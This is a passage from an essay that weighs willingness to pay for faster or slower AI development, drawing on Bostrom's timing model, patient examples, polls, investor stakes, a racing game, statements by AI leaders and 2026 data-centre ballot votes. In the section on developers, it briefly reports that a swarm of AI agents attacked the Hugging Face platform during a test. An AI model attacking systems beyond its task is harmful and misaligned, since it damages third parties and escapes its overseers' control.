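| 40 years (Bostrom's average) | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 10 years | 48% | none | 4 months |
| 2 years | 82% | none | none |

(Bostrom calculated the two waits in the second row. The other figures apply the same formula.)

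At a 50% risk of extinction, a person with 60 years left to live should want to wait almost 13 years, while a person with two years left should want no delay.

Even this table probably makes young people look too impatient. Bostrom's formula keeps each person's annual chance of dying constant, at 2.5% for the average person, but most of a young person's risk comes decades later. Bostrom puts a healthy 20-year-old's chance of dying in the next year at 0.05–0.08%. Someone who cares mainly about living long enough to benefit from superintelligence should want it a year sooner only if their chance of dying in that year is greater than the catastrophe risk that hurrying adds. For a 20-year-old who expects it within a decade or two, an added risk of 0.1 percentage points is enough to make waiting better. A young life-extension advocate who takes the danger seriously may therefore have reason to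 favor slower development, while a 75-year-old with the same beliefs has reason to favor faster development. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, which balances similar dangers, warns that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept riskier gambles than would be best for humanity.

Bostrom recommends that developers reach the most advanced AI quickly and then perhaps pause for months or a few years before deploying it, an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Safety work would be most productive during the pause because researchers could study the actual system. In some of the paper's scenarios, it is best to speed up development, partly to reach this pause sooner.

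### Would people accept Bostrom's bargain?

The mathematician Olle Häggström was appalled by the paper. In *Full speed ahead!*, he objects that it leaves out future generations and never mentions consent, although building superintelligence would put everyone's life at risk. He would require the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population. He also thinks that most ordinary people, if asked what risk of an AI apocalypse they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000, would reject even 1% and find the question absurd. This is a guess, but the polls on pace make it more believable than an answer anywhere near 97%. Häggström is 58 and worries about being killed by AI before he turns 65, so being closer to old age doesn't always make a person more eager for fast AI development.

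Readers made similar points in the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. One wrote that people want their children to be happy and the world not to end, and that a count of life-years captures neither. Another noted that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have gambled everything on a tiny chance of immortality. A defender replied that people act as if they care little about the distant future, since birth rates are falling and politics is mostly about the living. That is a reasonable answer about unborn descendants, but a catastrophe would also kill children and grandchildren who are already alive.

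Bostrom replied that the paper examines one moral perspective, which need not be the right one overall. He argues that the effects of concern for family may roughly cancel out, because grandparents would accept delay for their grandchildren and the young would accept haste for their grandparents. The paper also lists reasons people's stated preferences may differ from what its models imply, including love for a grandchild and different beliefs about the risk.

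### A patient with two years to live

An example with a more modest cure shows how much family can matter. Suppose a patient will die in two years without a cure, and a cure would add *G* years to their life. Developing AI one year faster gives them a chance *q* of getting the cure in time, but also adds *d* to the risk of a catastrophe that kills everyone. For simplicity, assume that the catastrophe would happen immediately and that the patient has no chance of a cure at the current pace.

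At the current pace, the patient lives 2 more years. At the faster pace, they can expect (1 − d)(2 + qG) years. They should want speed if the second number is larger, which means that

q > 2d/[(1 − d)G].

If the cure adds 20 years and the extra catastrophe risk is 2%, the patient breaks even when *q*, the chance of a cure, is only 0.2%. The chance of a cure can be this much smaller than the catastrophe risk because a catastrophe would take only two years from the patient.

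Now suppose the patient has two children with 50 years left each and cares about each of those years half as much as a year of their own life. A catastrophe would then cost the patient a further 50 years, and the condition becomes

q > 52d/[(1 − d)G].

| Added catastrophe risk (d) | Own life only, cure adds 20 years | Own life only, cure adds 5 years | With two children, cure adds 20 years | With two children, cure adds 5 years |
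|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.4% | 2.6% | 10.5% |
| 2% | 0.2% | 0.8% | 5.3% | 21.2% |
| 5% | 0.5% | 2.1% | 13.7% | 54.7% |

(Each entry is the smallest *q* at which the patient should want faster AI.)

Caring about the two children multiplies the necessary chance of a cure by 26. The children's love for their parent would not cancel this out. If *d* is 2%, each child loses one expected year of life from the hurry. If *q* is 1%, the parent gains less than two months, which is worth less than one month to a child who cares half as much about the parent's life as about their own. (The children might also gain from faster AI, which the example ignores.)

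Faster AI development that brings every cure forward by one year helps this patient only if their cure would otherwise have arrived in the third year from now. A cure due sooner would have saved them anyway, and one due later would still come too late. So *q* is the chance that the cure was due in that year.

The heads of AI companies, which benefit from hopes of medical breakthroughs, encourage high estimates. Constantin's *Can AI cure cancer?* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei told investors AI could cure cancer within a decade. If the cure is equally likely to arrive in any of the next ten years, *q* is 10%. That is enough for the parent in most rows of the table if the cure adds 20 years. TechSpot's *OpenAI president says AI could make death a choice* (2026) reports a prediction of major medical breakthroughs within 18 months. The doctors in Constantin's article call Amodei's timetable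 impossible, and Shrivastav's *AI To End Cancer, Alzheimer's & Heart Disease?* reports that drug executives and medical experts doubt AI can get around clinical trials and regulatory approval. Bostrom agrees that trials would delay the benefits of AI that falls short of superintelligence.

Trials are a particular problem for someone with two years to live. A drug that will reach patients in the third year from now is probably already in trials, so faster AI can't speed up its discovery. For this patient, *q* is likely to be well below 1% unless AI also shortens testing or patients can get drugs before approval. People with five to fifteen years left may gain more from a faster pace than those closest to death. They are still likely to die before a cure arrives at a slower pace of development, but researchers have time to turn a new discovery into a treatment for them.

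Jones's figure of $250,000 per year of life converts the example into money. Let *q* be 1%, *d* be 2% and *G* be 20 years. A patient who thinks only of their own life gains about 0.16 expected years and would pay about $39,000 for the faster pace. The parent of two, who has the same illness, loses the equivalent of about 0.84 years and would pay about $211,000 to keep AI development from speeding up.

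The $39,000 could be too low. People who will soon die have little use for money except to pay for care or leave to heirs, which raises their WTP. Economists call this the dead-anyway effect. A patient with no heirs might pay everything they own for a small chance. In a study Bostrom cites, more than two-thirds of hospital patients aged 80 and over would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The relatives or others who answered on their behalf underestimated this reluctance. The result suggests a high WTP for extra time, but also that people near death think they have a lot to lose by gambling with the time they have left.

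### Hoping for cures but wanting AI slowed

Older Americans are the most likely to say AI is developing too fast, which is the opposite of what we would expect if closeness to death made people want speed. YouGov's *Most Americans say artificial intelligence AI development moving too fast* (2026) reports that 79% of people aged 65 and over said so in a poll on 9–11 May, compared with 64% of those under 30. YouGov's *More expect artificial intelligence AI affect economy negatively than positively* (2026) found a similar pattern three weeks later, with 18% of people aged 45 and over thinking the pace was about right, compared with 28% of younger adults.

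Older Americans are more hopeful than younger ones about AI in medicine, so low hopes for medicine don't explain why so many of them think AI is moving too fast. When the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked in February–March 2026 about AI's effect on medical research and discoveries, 63% of people aged 65 and over expected a positive effect, compared with 43% of those under 30. Medicine was the only one of the 13 areas in the Annenberg surveys where more people expected good than harm, by 57% to 16%. Even if the two polls' answers overlap as little as possible, about 42% of older Americans both expect AI to help medicine and think it is moving too fast.

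| | Under 30 | 65 and over | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is moving too fast | 64% | 79% | YouGov |
| Positive effect on medical research | 43% | 63% | Annenberg Public Policy Center |
| Very negative effect on the US | 30% | 14% | Annenberg Public Policy Center |
| Very positive effect on the US | 4% | 8% | Annenberg Public Policy Center |
| Strongly oppose a local data centre | 55% | 38% | Annenberg Public Policy Center |
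| Government has done too little to regulate AI | 74% | 70% | Annenberg Public Policy Center |

(The last four rows come from the summer of 2026.)

The table also suggests that older people hold their view less strongly. They are more likely than the young to say "too fast" but only about half as likely to expect a very negative effect on the country, and they are less often strongly opposed to a local data centre. Pew Research Center's *Young adults are more skeptical about AI’s future impact* (2026) found that 29% of people aged 65 and over didn't know how AI would affect them personally, compared with 12% of those under 30. Most older people are also retired, so AI does not threaten their income. Older people therefore add to the number who favour slower AI but may lower the average intensity on that side.

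Older people may see no conflict between these answers. They can want AI to read scans and design drugs and still think chatbots and fake videos are spreading too quickly. General questions about pace leave out the possibility that slower AI means slower medicine, and some older people might answer differently if it were included. They might also be thinking of their grandchildren, as Bostrom suggests.

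Most people over 65 are not close to death and may live another decade or more, so their answers are only indirect evidence of what dying people want.

### What patients say about AI

Surveys of patients are more relevant, but they cover AI in medical care, not the pace of AI development. The news site Refractor describes a survey of 13,806 patients in radiology departments, where people with many different conditions go for scans. Overall, 57.6% viewed medical AI positively, but patients with more severe illnesses had more negative attitudes, which is the opposite of what the argument from desperation predicts.

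There are other explanations for the result. A very ill patient in a radiology department may be picturing a computer misreading their scan, and could still want AI to discover a cure. Also, 83.3% of patients who called themselves AI experts were positive, compared with 38.0% of those who knew little about AI. If the sickest patients also knew the least about it, that could account for some of the link with severity.

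In an Ohio State University poll of 1,007 adults from the general public, 42% were open to AI as part of their own care, down from 52% in 2024 (Lindell (2026), in *Patients Are Becoming Less Open to AI in Healthcare*). Matthew Zachary, an advocate for cancer patients, complains that companies are rushing to build AI products for patients without asking whether they want them (Zachary (2026), in *Come With Me If You Want To Live*). This evidence is compatible with a strong wish for faster cures, but it doesn't suggest that illness makes people support faster AI in general.

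### How many people are in this group?

About 1% of Americans die each year, so roughly 2% have less than two years to live. That equals the share who told Pew and YouGov that AI is advancing too slowly. If everyone with less than two years to live wanted faster AI, they alone would account for that 2%, leaving no room for investors, developers or enthusiasts. The comparison is loose, because very ill people seldom answer surveys and many people who will die within two years don't know it. Still, a dying person often has several close relatives, and if illness in the family usually made people want faster AI, much more than 2% of the public would say AI is advancing too slowly.

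A reasonable guess is that fewer than 1% of adults want AI to speed up mainly because they or someone they love is seriously ill. Life-extension advocates would add to that share, but nobody seems to have counted them, and the younger ones have less reason to hurry.

No published survey appears to have asked seriously ill people what they would pay for AI to arrive sooner, so their WTP has to be estimated from examples like the one above. If 1% of adults would each pay $39,000 for an extra year of speed, they would add $390 per adult to mean WTP. If they would each pay $200,000, which the earlier calculations used as a typical person's total wealth, they would add $2,000. That is half of what the 2% of voters who both expect extinction and rank AI among their top issues would add on the other side if they also paid $200,000 each. The 63% of adults who say AI is advancing too quickly would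 have to be willing to pay an average of about $3,200 each to offset the $2,000.

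## How much is speed worth to investors, developers and users?

Investors have the largest sums of money at stake in the pace of AI. In March 2026, Bloomberg Law's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* put the combined spending plans of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft at $650 billion. Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026) totaled the four companies' late-October forecasts at $720–740 billion, or about $2,700 per American adult.

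| Company | Forecast for 2026, made in January | Forecast for 2026, made in October |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Google | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Microsoft | $140 billion or more (estimate) | $170 billion |

Most of this money buys data centres and the computers inside them, though some has little to do with AI, since Amazon also builds warehouses. Spending this much has reduced the companies' combined free cash flow, the money left after investment, to $62 billion over the past twelve months, from $209 billion a year earlier. Fitzgerald thinks they will probably spend a trillion dollars in 2027 unless the industry slows down.

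This enormous spending shows only what companies expect to earn, given what their rivals are doing. People might pay much more or much less than this to live in a world where AI develops faster, or might even pay for it to develop more slowly.

### What a one-year delay would cost shareholders

Suppose that investors value the profits they expect from future AI progress at *V*, and that they require a return of *r* a year. If all of those profits arrive a year late, they are worth V/(1 + r) today, so shareholders lose

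V × r/(1 + r).

If *V* is $10 trillion and *r* is 10%, the loss from a one-year delay is about $900 billion. This assumes that the delay affects every company equally, that later profits are as large as they would have been, and that the companies' future spending is also delayed by a year.

Nobody can observe *V*, and $10 trillion is a round guess. For comparison, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports that shares in Google's parent, Alphabet, fell almost 13% in one day in October, erasing $500 billion. That implies Alphabet was worth about $3.9 trillion beforehand, though much of that value came from search advertising rather than from AI that doesn't exist yet. The loss from a year's delay is about $450 billion if *V* is $5 trillion and about $1.8 trillion if it is $20 trillion.

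The money already invested gives a rough check. The four companies have spent over $2 trillion on capital projects in their history, and a 10% return on that for one year is $200 billion. Equipment that stood idle would also lose value. Servers and networking equipment last about six years and make up about 65% of Google's recent technical investment. If that share held for the whole $2 trillion, a year of idleness would add about $220 billion. But a slower pace needn't leave equipment idle. Microsoft's finance chief told analysts that demand still exceeds supply, so companies could use the machines to run today's models.

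Most Americans would lose very little of the $900 billion. The richest 1% own more than half of US stock wealth (International Business Times, *Wall Street Is Trading Near Record Highs*, 2026). The top 10% own 88% of the stocks that households hold outside retirement accounts (Liverance, *$1 Million in Stocks Puts You Ahead*, 2026). *The Richest 1% of Americans Own 88 Times More Stock* (Duprey, 2026) compares the top 1% with the bottom half. The table combines these figures, taking the top 1%'s share as exactly half.

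| Group, by wealth | Share of stocks | Loss per adult from a one-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| Richest 1% | 50% | $167,000 |
| Next 9% | 38% | $14,000 |
| Next 40% | 11.4% | $950 |
| Poorer half | 0.6% | $38 |
| All adults | 100% | $3,300 |

(The figures assume 270 million adults and no foreign shareholders. Foreigners do own American shares, so the true losses per adult are lower, and including retirement accounts would spread them more widely.)

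The average loss is nearly 90 times the loss in the poorer half. If people cared only about their shares, the mean would be far above the median, and the skew would run towards faster AI. To offset $3,300 per adult, the 63% who told Pew that AI is advancing too quickly would have to be willing to pay about $5,300 each on average to slow it.

Wealth is concentrated even within the top 1%. Households in the richest 0.1% have more than $200 million on average, and their wealth has more than doubled since 2019 (Osmonbekov, 2026, *The new K-shaped economy splits the rich from the ultra-rich*). A few thousand people with large holdings in AI companies could therefore move the mean, unless we give a rich person's dollar less weight than a poor person's.

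### Why shareholders' losses are not their willingness to pay

A delay could also reduce shareholders' own risk of death. If a statistical life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1.7% risk of death is worth about $167,000. Someone in the richest 1% should therefore want the delay if it cuts their risk of dying in an AI catastrophe by more than 1.7 percentage points. The threshold is 0.14 points for the next 9% and about one in 260,000 for someone in the poorer half. The true thresholds for the rich are lower, because they can afford to pay more for safety than the average person. An investor who has a p(doom) of 10% and thinks a year's delay would cut the risk by a fifth should want the delay, despite the loss on their shares.

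Some of the expected profit is also a transfer from other people. Suppose an AI system takes over a job that paid $60,000 a year, and the employer pays $20,000 for the system. The employer gains $40,000 and the AI company gains $20,000 before its costs, but the worker loses $60,000. Unless the worker finds something else useful to do, society gains only their free time. If they find another job at $45,000, society gains $45,000 minus the cost of running the system, which is less than the two companies gain.

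AI companies can also profit by taking revenue from rivals. Google's search revenue grew by 12% in the third quarter, down from 19% in the first, and Chittum describes fears that AI is taking some of that business. When revenue moves from a search engine to a chatbot, one set of shareholders gains at the expense of another, so investors who own the whole market gain only the winners' gains minus the losers' losses.

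Profits can also understate the value of progress, because customers usually get most of the benefit of a new technology. *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (Nordhaus, 2004) estimates that innovators captured only about 2% of the value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001. If AI follows that pattern and turns out to be safe, shareholders would bear only a small part of the losses from delay, and the public could lose far more from slow AI than it realises. But willingness to pay depends on what people expect, and most Americans don't expect gains on that scale.

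### Two companies in a race

A company may also spend heavily to go faster while preferring that everyone went slower. In a simple example, two companies each choose whether to race or slow down. Each payoff is the value of the outcome to a company's owners, in hundreds of billions of dollars, after allowing for the risk of a disaster.

| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | A gets 4, B gets 4 | A gets 1, B gets 5 |
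| **A races** | A gets 5, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

Company A does better by racing whether company B slows down (5 rather than 4) or races (2 rather than 1). The same is true for B, so both race and get 2, although both would get 4 if they slowed down together. Each would pay up to $200 billion for a binding agreement to slow down, yet an outsider would see both spending as much as they could on speed.

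If the only change is that each company gets 4.5 when both race, racing is still the better choice whatever the other company does, but neither company would want an agreement. The two cases produce the same spending with opposite preferences about the pace, so we can't tell from capital spending alone which case is real.

Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, came close to describing the first case when an analyst asked about spending. Fitzgerald quotes him as saying that spreading the investment over 25 years "might be more convenient", but that this isn't Amazon's situation. Jassy was talking about cash, not safety, and he also called AI a once-in-a-lifetime opportunity.

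In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement arguing that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing automated AI research, in which AI systems help to build their successors. The signatories include the most senior scientists at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. They asked for the ability to slow down rather than for a slower pace now, so some may be content with today's speed and worried only about what comes next.

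### Developers are divided

Several heads of AI companies went further in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for companies to improve their models' capabilities more slowly. The essay's reasons are that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build the next generation of AI, and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during a test. Amodei argued that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, and that a coordinated slowdown would provide this time without companies losing their commercial advantage.

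Amodei wants this slowdown even though he predicts in the same essay that AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5–10 years. He also mentions that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, proposes legislation that would, among other things, limit how fast AI can improve itself, but it still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might get ahead. Anthropic also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, as Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, and will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to research more capable ones. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

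The delay is better evidence of Amodei's preferences than the essays. If a company worth $1 trillion received all its future profits six weeks late, its shareholders would lose about $11 billion at a 10% return, even if no customers left for a rival. Calling for rules that bind everyone costs less, and those rules could protect the companies already ahead. But a company that gave up six weeks might not give up a year.

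Other leaders took different positions, which Huamani (2026) collected in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*.

| Leader | Position in September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | AI progress will stay rapid but "should be slower than it otherwise could be" |
| Elon Musk, xAI | "Dario is right" |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | The direction of Amodei's plan is correct, but the details need work |
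| Satya Nadella, Microsoft | Welcomes "deliberate pacing", but a few companies shouldn't control it |
| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | Each company should make its own technology safe, at its own pace |
| Jensen Huang, Nvidia | Market forces are enough, and "we don't need any new laws" |

Altman's wording doesn't make clear whether he wants AI to develop faster or slower than it does now. If AI is accelerating, a pace slower than the fastest possible might still be faster than today's. Zuckerberg and Huang oppose a coordinated slowdown, but neither asked for AI to develop faster than it does now. Huang's company sells the chips that AI runs on, so a slowdown would probably reduce its sales. People within the same company also disagree. Meta's chief scientist signed the employees' statement two months before Zuckerberg rejected a slowdown.

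Surveys of researchers suggest that opinion has moved towards slowing. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues, 2024) reports an October 2023 survey that asked 120 AI experts and 400 registered voters whether to respond to risks from advanced AI by accelerating progress, maintaining the current rate, slowing down or pausing indefinitely. Voters were much more likely than experts to want a slower pace, by a gap far too large to be chance. However, the researchers recruited the experts by emailing 8,000 conference paper authors, of whom only 1.5% took part. The question also presented pace as a way of dealing with risks, which probably made slowing more attractive to both groups.

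In Grace and colleagues' larger survey from the same autumn, researchers were almost evenly split, but in the newer survey that Sandle reported, more than half favour slowing or stopping. If the newer sample is representative, the median researcher now favours at least slowing down, like the median voter.

In 2024, Pew compared more than 5,000 members of the public with over 1,000 people who had published on AI, and found these experts much more optimistic about AI, particularly in medicine, the economy and education (Loakman and Lin, 2026, *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*). Pew found that 56% of the experts but only 17% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. Despite their optimism, most experts (56%) worried that the government would regulate AI too little, almost the same share as among the public (58%).

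The two groups may also weigh the same dangers differently. In *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025) asked 119 academic experts and 1,110 members of the public to judge scenarios drawn from a list of 71. Experts saw less risk and more benefit than the public did, and gave risk less weight relative to benefit when judging a scenario's overall value.

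Financial interest could explain part of this. In Loakman and Lin's 2025 survey, 31% of practitioners but only 4% of the public supported letting companies train AI on copyrighted material without the owners' explicit consent. Loakman and Lin point out that practitioners are often highly paid and that easier access to data could help their careers. Their sample was small (76 practitioners and 212 others) and came from email lists and social media, but the gap is large.

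Even if every developer wanted speed, their own financial stakes would not change the mean much. If 20,000 people at the leading companies each had $10 million in shares that depended on future progress, a year's delay would cost each of them about $900,000. Their combined loss would be only $67 per American adult.

### The case for acceleration

The investor Marc Andreessen has made the best-known moral case for speed. *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) says, "We believe any deceleration of AI will cost lives", and calls deaths that a delayed AI could have prevented "a form of murder". In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), he calls the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity "a profound category error", arguing that AI is a machine people build and control, with no desires of its own.

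The argument depends heavily on that dismissal. About 62 million people die each year. If AI were about to prevent all deaths, a year's delay would cost 62 million lives. That is the same as the expected number of deaths from a 0.75% chance of killing all 8.2 billion people alive. So even in this extreme case, the delay would save lives if it cut the risk of extinction by more than about 0.75 percentage points. If AI would prevent only a tenth of deaths at first, a cut of 0.08 points would be enough. Andreessen thinks there is no such risk to cut, which makes every delay a pure loss. (The comparison counts lives and not years of life. Many of the people who die in an ordinary year are old, so counting years would favour delay more.)

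*Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that President Trump told reporters, two days after the call for a slowdown, that whoever wins with AI wins. His argument for speed is a reason to be ahead of China, which a faster pace everywhere would not achieve. Someone who accepts it might want American AI to speed up and Chinese AI to slow down, and their willingness to pay for faster development worldwide could be zero.

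Andreessen invests in AI companies and stands to profit if governments listen, but he may also believe what he writes. AI company leaders who warn about the technology may also have both motives, since new rules might help their companies. How people on both sides spend money outside their own businesses, including on donations to candidates, is a more direct test of their motives.

### Do users want better AI sooner?

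Hundreds of millions of people use AI without investing in it, and share prices don't reflect how much they value it. Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson (2025), in *AI's Overlooked $97 Billion Contribution to the Economy*, estimated this value by asking Americans how much they would need to be paid to go without generative AI (chatbots, image generators and similar tools) for a month. The average among users was $98, or about $97 billion a year across 82 million users. The survey dates from late 2024, and both the tools and the number of users have grown since.

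The $98 a month is the value of having AI at all, and a slower pace would not take away the tools that people already have. Users would lose the improvement they would otherwise have had by then. Suppose a year of progress makes AI a fifth more valuable to its users. At $98 a month, AI is worth $1,176 a year to each of them, so a one-year delay would cost each user about $235 a year for as long as progress continued at that rate. If half of adults are users, that is about $118 per adult per year. If a year of progress doubled the value of AI, the first year's loss would be $588 per adult.

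Either amount could add up over many years, but both are small compared with what a typical person would pay to avoid even a 1% risk of death.

Not all users want the improvement, either. In the Quinnipiac poll that Bloomberg Law reported in March, 55% of Americans said AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives. Heavy users are about evenly divided on what AI will do to the country. Stephanie Stewart, a Utah teacher who spoke to Ortutay and Sanders, regularly uses AI to create assignments, but she is deeply concerned about its effects on children and frustrated that the president opposes regulating it. She might want a lot of money to give up her own AI tools and still be willing to pay something for AI to develop more slowly.

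In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023), Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues asked university students how much they would need to be paid to leave TikTok for four weeks. The average was $59 if other students stayed on it, but students would have paid an average of $28 to have everyone at their university leave, themselves included. Much of TikTok's value to them came from not being left out while others used it.

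Some uses of AI probably work the same way. A job applicant may need a chatbot to write a polished letter only because other applicants have one, and a better chatbot for everyone would give none of them an advantage. Other uses, such as translating a doctor's letter, are helpful whatever anyone else does. A survey that asks each person about giving up AI while everyone else keeps it counts both kinds of use in full, so a figure of $98 a month could be consistent with either a positive or a negative WTP for faster progress.

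## What do votes, campaign money and activism show?

Americans had a chance to act on their views about AI in the midterm congressional elections of 3 November 2026. Some towns voted on data centres, donors spent tens of millions of dollars on candidates, and residents collected signatures and protested. Answering a poll takes almost no effort, while each of these actions takes some time or money, though the amount ranges from a few seconds in a polling booth to a $25 million donation.

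### Ballot measures on data centres

Lundry (2026), in *Data Center Doldrums*, counted 47 local measures about data centres across ten states. The side that wanted restrictions won 46 of them, with a median of about 77% of the vote. Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, counted 41 measures, and the restrictive side won 40. Voters passed 27 that limited or opposed data centres and rejected 13 that would have helped developers. Lundry apparently used a broader definition, since nine of the 47 measures did not mention data centres in their ballot wording.

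| Type of measure | Number | Average vote for the restrictive side |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions on a large data centre seeking a tax break | 1 | 87% |
| Advisory vote on whether to have data centres | 10 | 81% |
| Vote on a specific project | 6 | 79% |
| Ban on data centres of any size | 4 | 78% |
| Temporary halt | 7 | 74% |
| Ban above a certain size or power use | 14 | 71% |
| Procedural rules for large developments | 5 | 51% |

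(The figures are Lundry's.)

The restrictive side lost only once, in a vote on approval procedures. In Harwood, North Dakota, about 75% of 430 voters rejected a rule that would have required an independent review and a public hearing before the town approved large industrial projects. Some of those who rejected it may have disliked data centres but objected more to the extra bureaucracy.

The ballot results are lopsided, but they show which side people take and very little about how strongly they feel, because filling in one more box takes almost no effort for someone already at the polling station. Opposition averaged 81% in the ten advisory votes, the same as among people who took a side on a local data centre in Annenberg's summer survey. The exact match is partly luck, since the towns weren't a random sample of the country, but the ballot results look much like a poll of people with an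 opinion.

Getting a measure onto the ballot takes more effort. In Wilmington, Ohio, the city council rezoned about 546 acres for data centres in February, and residents gathered enough signatures to force four votes on the decision. The developer's deal reportedly collapsed over the summer, but about 80% still voted to overturn all four rezonings. *California city on track to pass ballot measure banning data centers* (Baustin, 2026) describes a similar effort in Monterey Park, a city of 60,000 near Los Angeles, where organisers hoped their June measure would inspire others. In November, 83% of voters in Alhambra, also near Los Angeles, voted to lock in a ban. These campaigns suggest that some opponents in each place cared a good deal, but a few dozen determined people can collect signatures from thousands who would otherwise barely have thought about the issue.

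A town that votes against a data centre can also give up benefits. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) lists jobs, investment and property tax revenue among those that developers can bring. Where majorities turned these down, the median voter evidently thought the harm was greater than the benefit. The margin of victory doesn't measure how much greater. If a data centre would have saved each household $300 a year in taxes, an opponent who valued its absence at $301 a year and one who valued it at $30,000 would have voted the same way.

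It is also doubtful that many of these voters wanted to slow AI. Lundry reports that Stockton University asked New Jersey voters about data centres in their own town, in the state and across the country. 65% opposed them in their town and 52% in the state, while voters split 40% to 40% on data centres nationally. At least a quarter of voters therefore opposed a data centre in their town without opposing them across the country, and the pace of AI depends on how many are built nationally. When the polling firm TrueDot asked people their main worry, 23% chose higher electricity bills and 15% chose harm from AI.

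Some objections do concern pace. Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, told focus groups that data centres power services such as GPS and Netflix. Mills quotes Buchanan as saying they replied that those services already worked fine, so "Why do we need more data centers?" People who answer like that see no value in further progress, so their willingness to pay for faster progress is zero or negative. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, heard voters complain more about a world that was moving faster and slipping out of their control than about anything AI had done.

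### How 56% and 1% can both be right

Surveys around the election differed widely on how much AI mattered to voters. EPIC, a privacy campaign group, claimed in the headline of its *Tech Insider* post that 56% of voters cited AI. That number matches the NBC News exit poll, which is presumably its source. Buchanan, by contrast, said AI came last among the things that drove people's votes, at 1%.

| Survey | What it asked | Answer |
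|---|---|---|
| NBC exit poll | Importance of AI and data centres to your vote for Congress | 23% crucial, 33% major |
| AP Voter Poll | Importance of AI data centres | about 25% crucial |
| TrueDot, first half of sample | How much candidates' positions on data centres influenced your vote | 57% "a lot" or "some" |
| TrueDot, second half of sample | Whether they influenced it at all, then how much | 33% influenced |
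| TrueDot, full sample | Most important issue in your vote | 3% data centres |
| NBC, October | Most important issue facing the country | 3% AI data centres |
| Cygnal, after the election | What drove your vote | 1% AI |

(Lundry reports the first five results. The NBC figure for October comes from Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026), and Cygnal's from Mills.)

Most of the difference comes from asking voters to rate issues rather than rank them. Voters in NBC's poll could call any number of issues crucial or major. Government corruption got 90%, the cost of living 89%, the war in Iran 74%, immigration enforcement 73% and AI 56%. These add up to 382%, so the average voter gave a high rating to almost four of the five. A voter who has to name a single issue will usually pick one of the other four, even if AI comes a close second.

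The AP Voter Poll surveyed about 80,000 voters in all 50 states, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026). About a quarter of them also said "crucial", which supports the more modest part of NBC's result. Agreement between two large surveys makes a sampling fluke unlikely, but both asked for ratings, and that format tends to make every issue look more important.

TrueDot's experiment suggests how much the wording of a question can matter. The firm randomly split 1,952 registered voters between two versions of a question about data centres. When asked directly how much data centres had influenced their vote, 57% reported an influence, compared with 33% when people could first say there had been none. The wording therefore accounted for 24 points. OpenAI paid for the survey and had reason to hope that anger about data centres wasn't deciding votes, but the random split makes the comparison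 trustworthy, and NBC's own October poll produced the same 3% for the top issue.

Neither number measures intensity in dollars. A high rating can mean strong feeling or just agreement that the subject matters, and a rank shows only salience. None of these questions was about the direction people wanted AI policy to take, though the wide opposition to data centres leaves little doubt about it in most cases. When asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, Cygnal's respondents put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies.

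If AI really drove only 1% of votes, it probably decided few races. When 1% of voters switch from one candidate to the other, the margin changes by two points. In South Carolina, where the Republican candidate's support for data centres became a campaign theme, the Senate race ended with a margin of 4.4 points.

### Candidates who ran against data centres

Many candidates who criticised AI or data centres won. According to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026), Democrats with hard-line positions on data centres took the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia from Republicans. After proposing a ban on superintelligence (Curi, 2026, *Three questions that will define AI's political power*), Abdul El-Sayed won a Senate seat in Michigan. His proposal concerns the pace of AI development much more directly than a promise about electricity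 bills does.

Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) reports that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by the time of writing were "AI boosters" on the magazine's scorecard. But Democrats were winning almost everywhere, for reasons that had little to do with AI. If nine in ten Republicans in close seats were boosters, we would expect 13 or 14 of any 15 losers to be boosters by chance. A fair test would compare Republican boosters with Republican sceptics in similar districts.

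Reason, a libertarian magazine that defends data centres, reports that Democrats whose advertising led with data centres tended to do worse than Democrats whose advertising didn't. The magazine suggests that Republicans had also turned against data centres, which left Democrats with no contrast to draw. Another possibility is that Democrats in difficult seats were more willing to try the message. Either way, the comparison doesn't support the idea that running against data centres won many votes.

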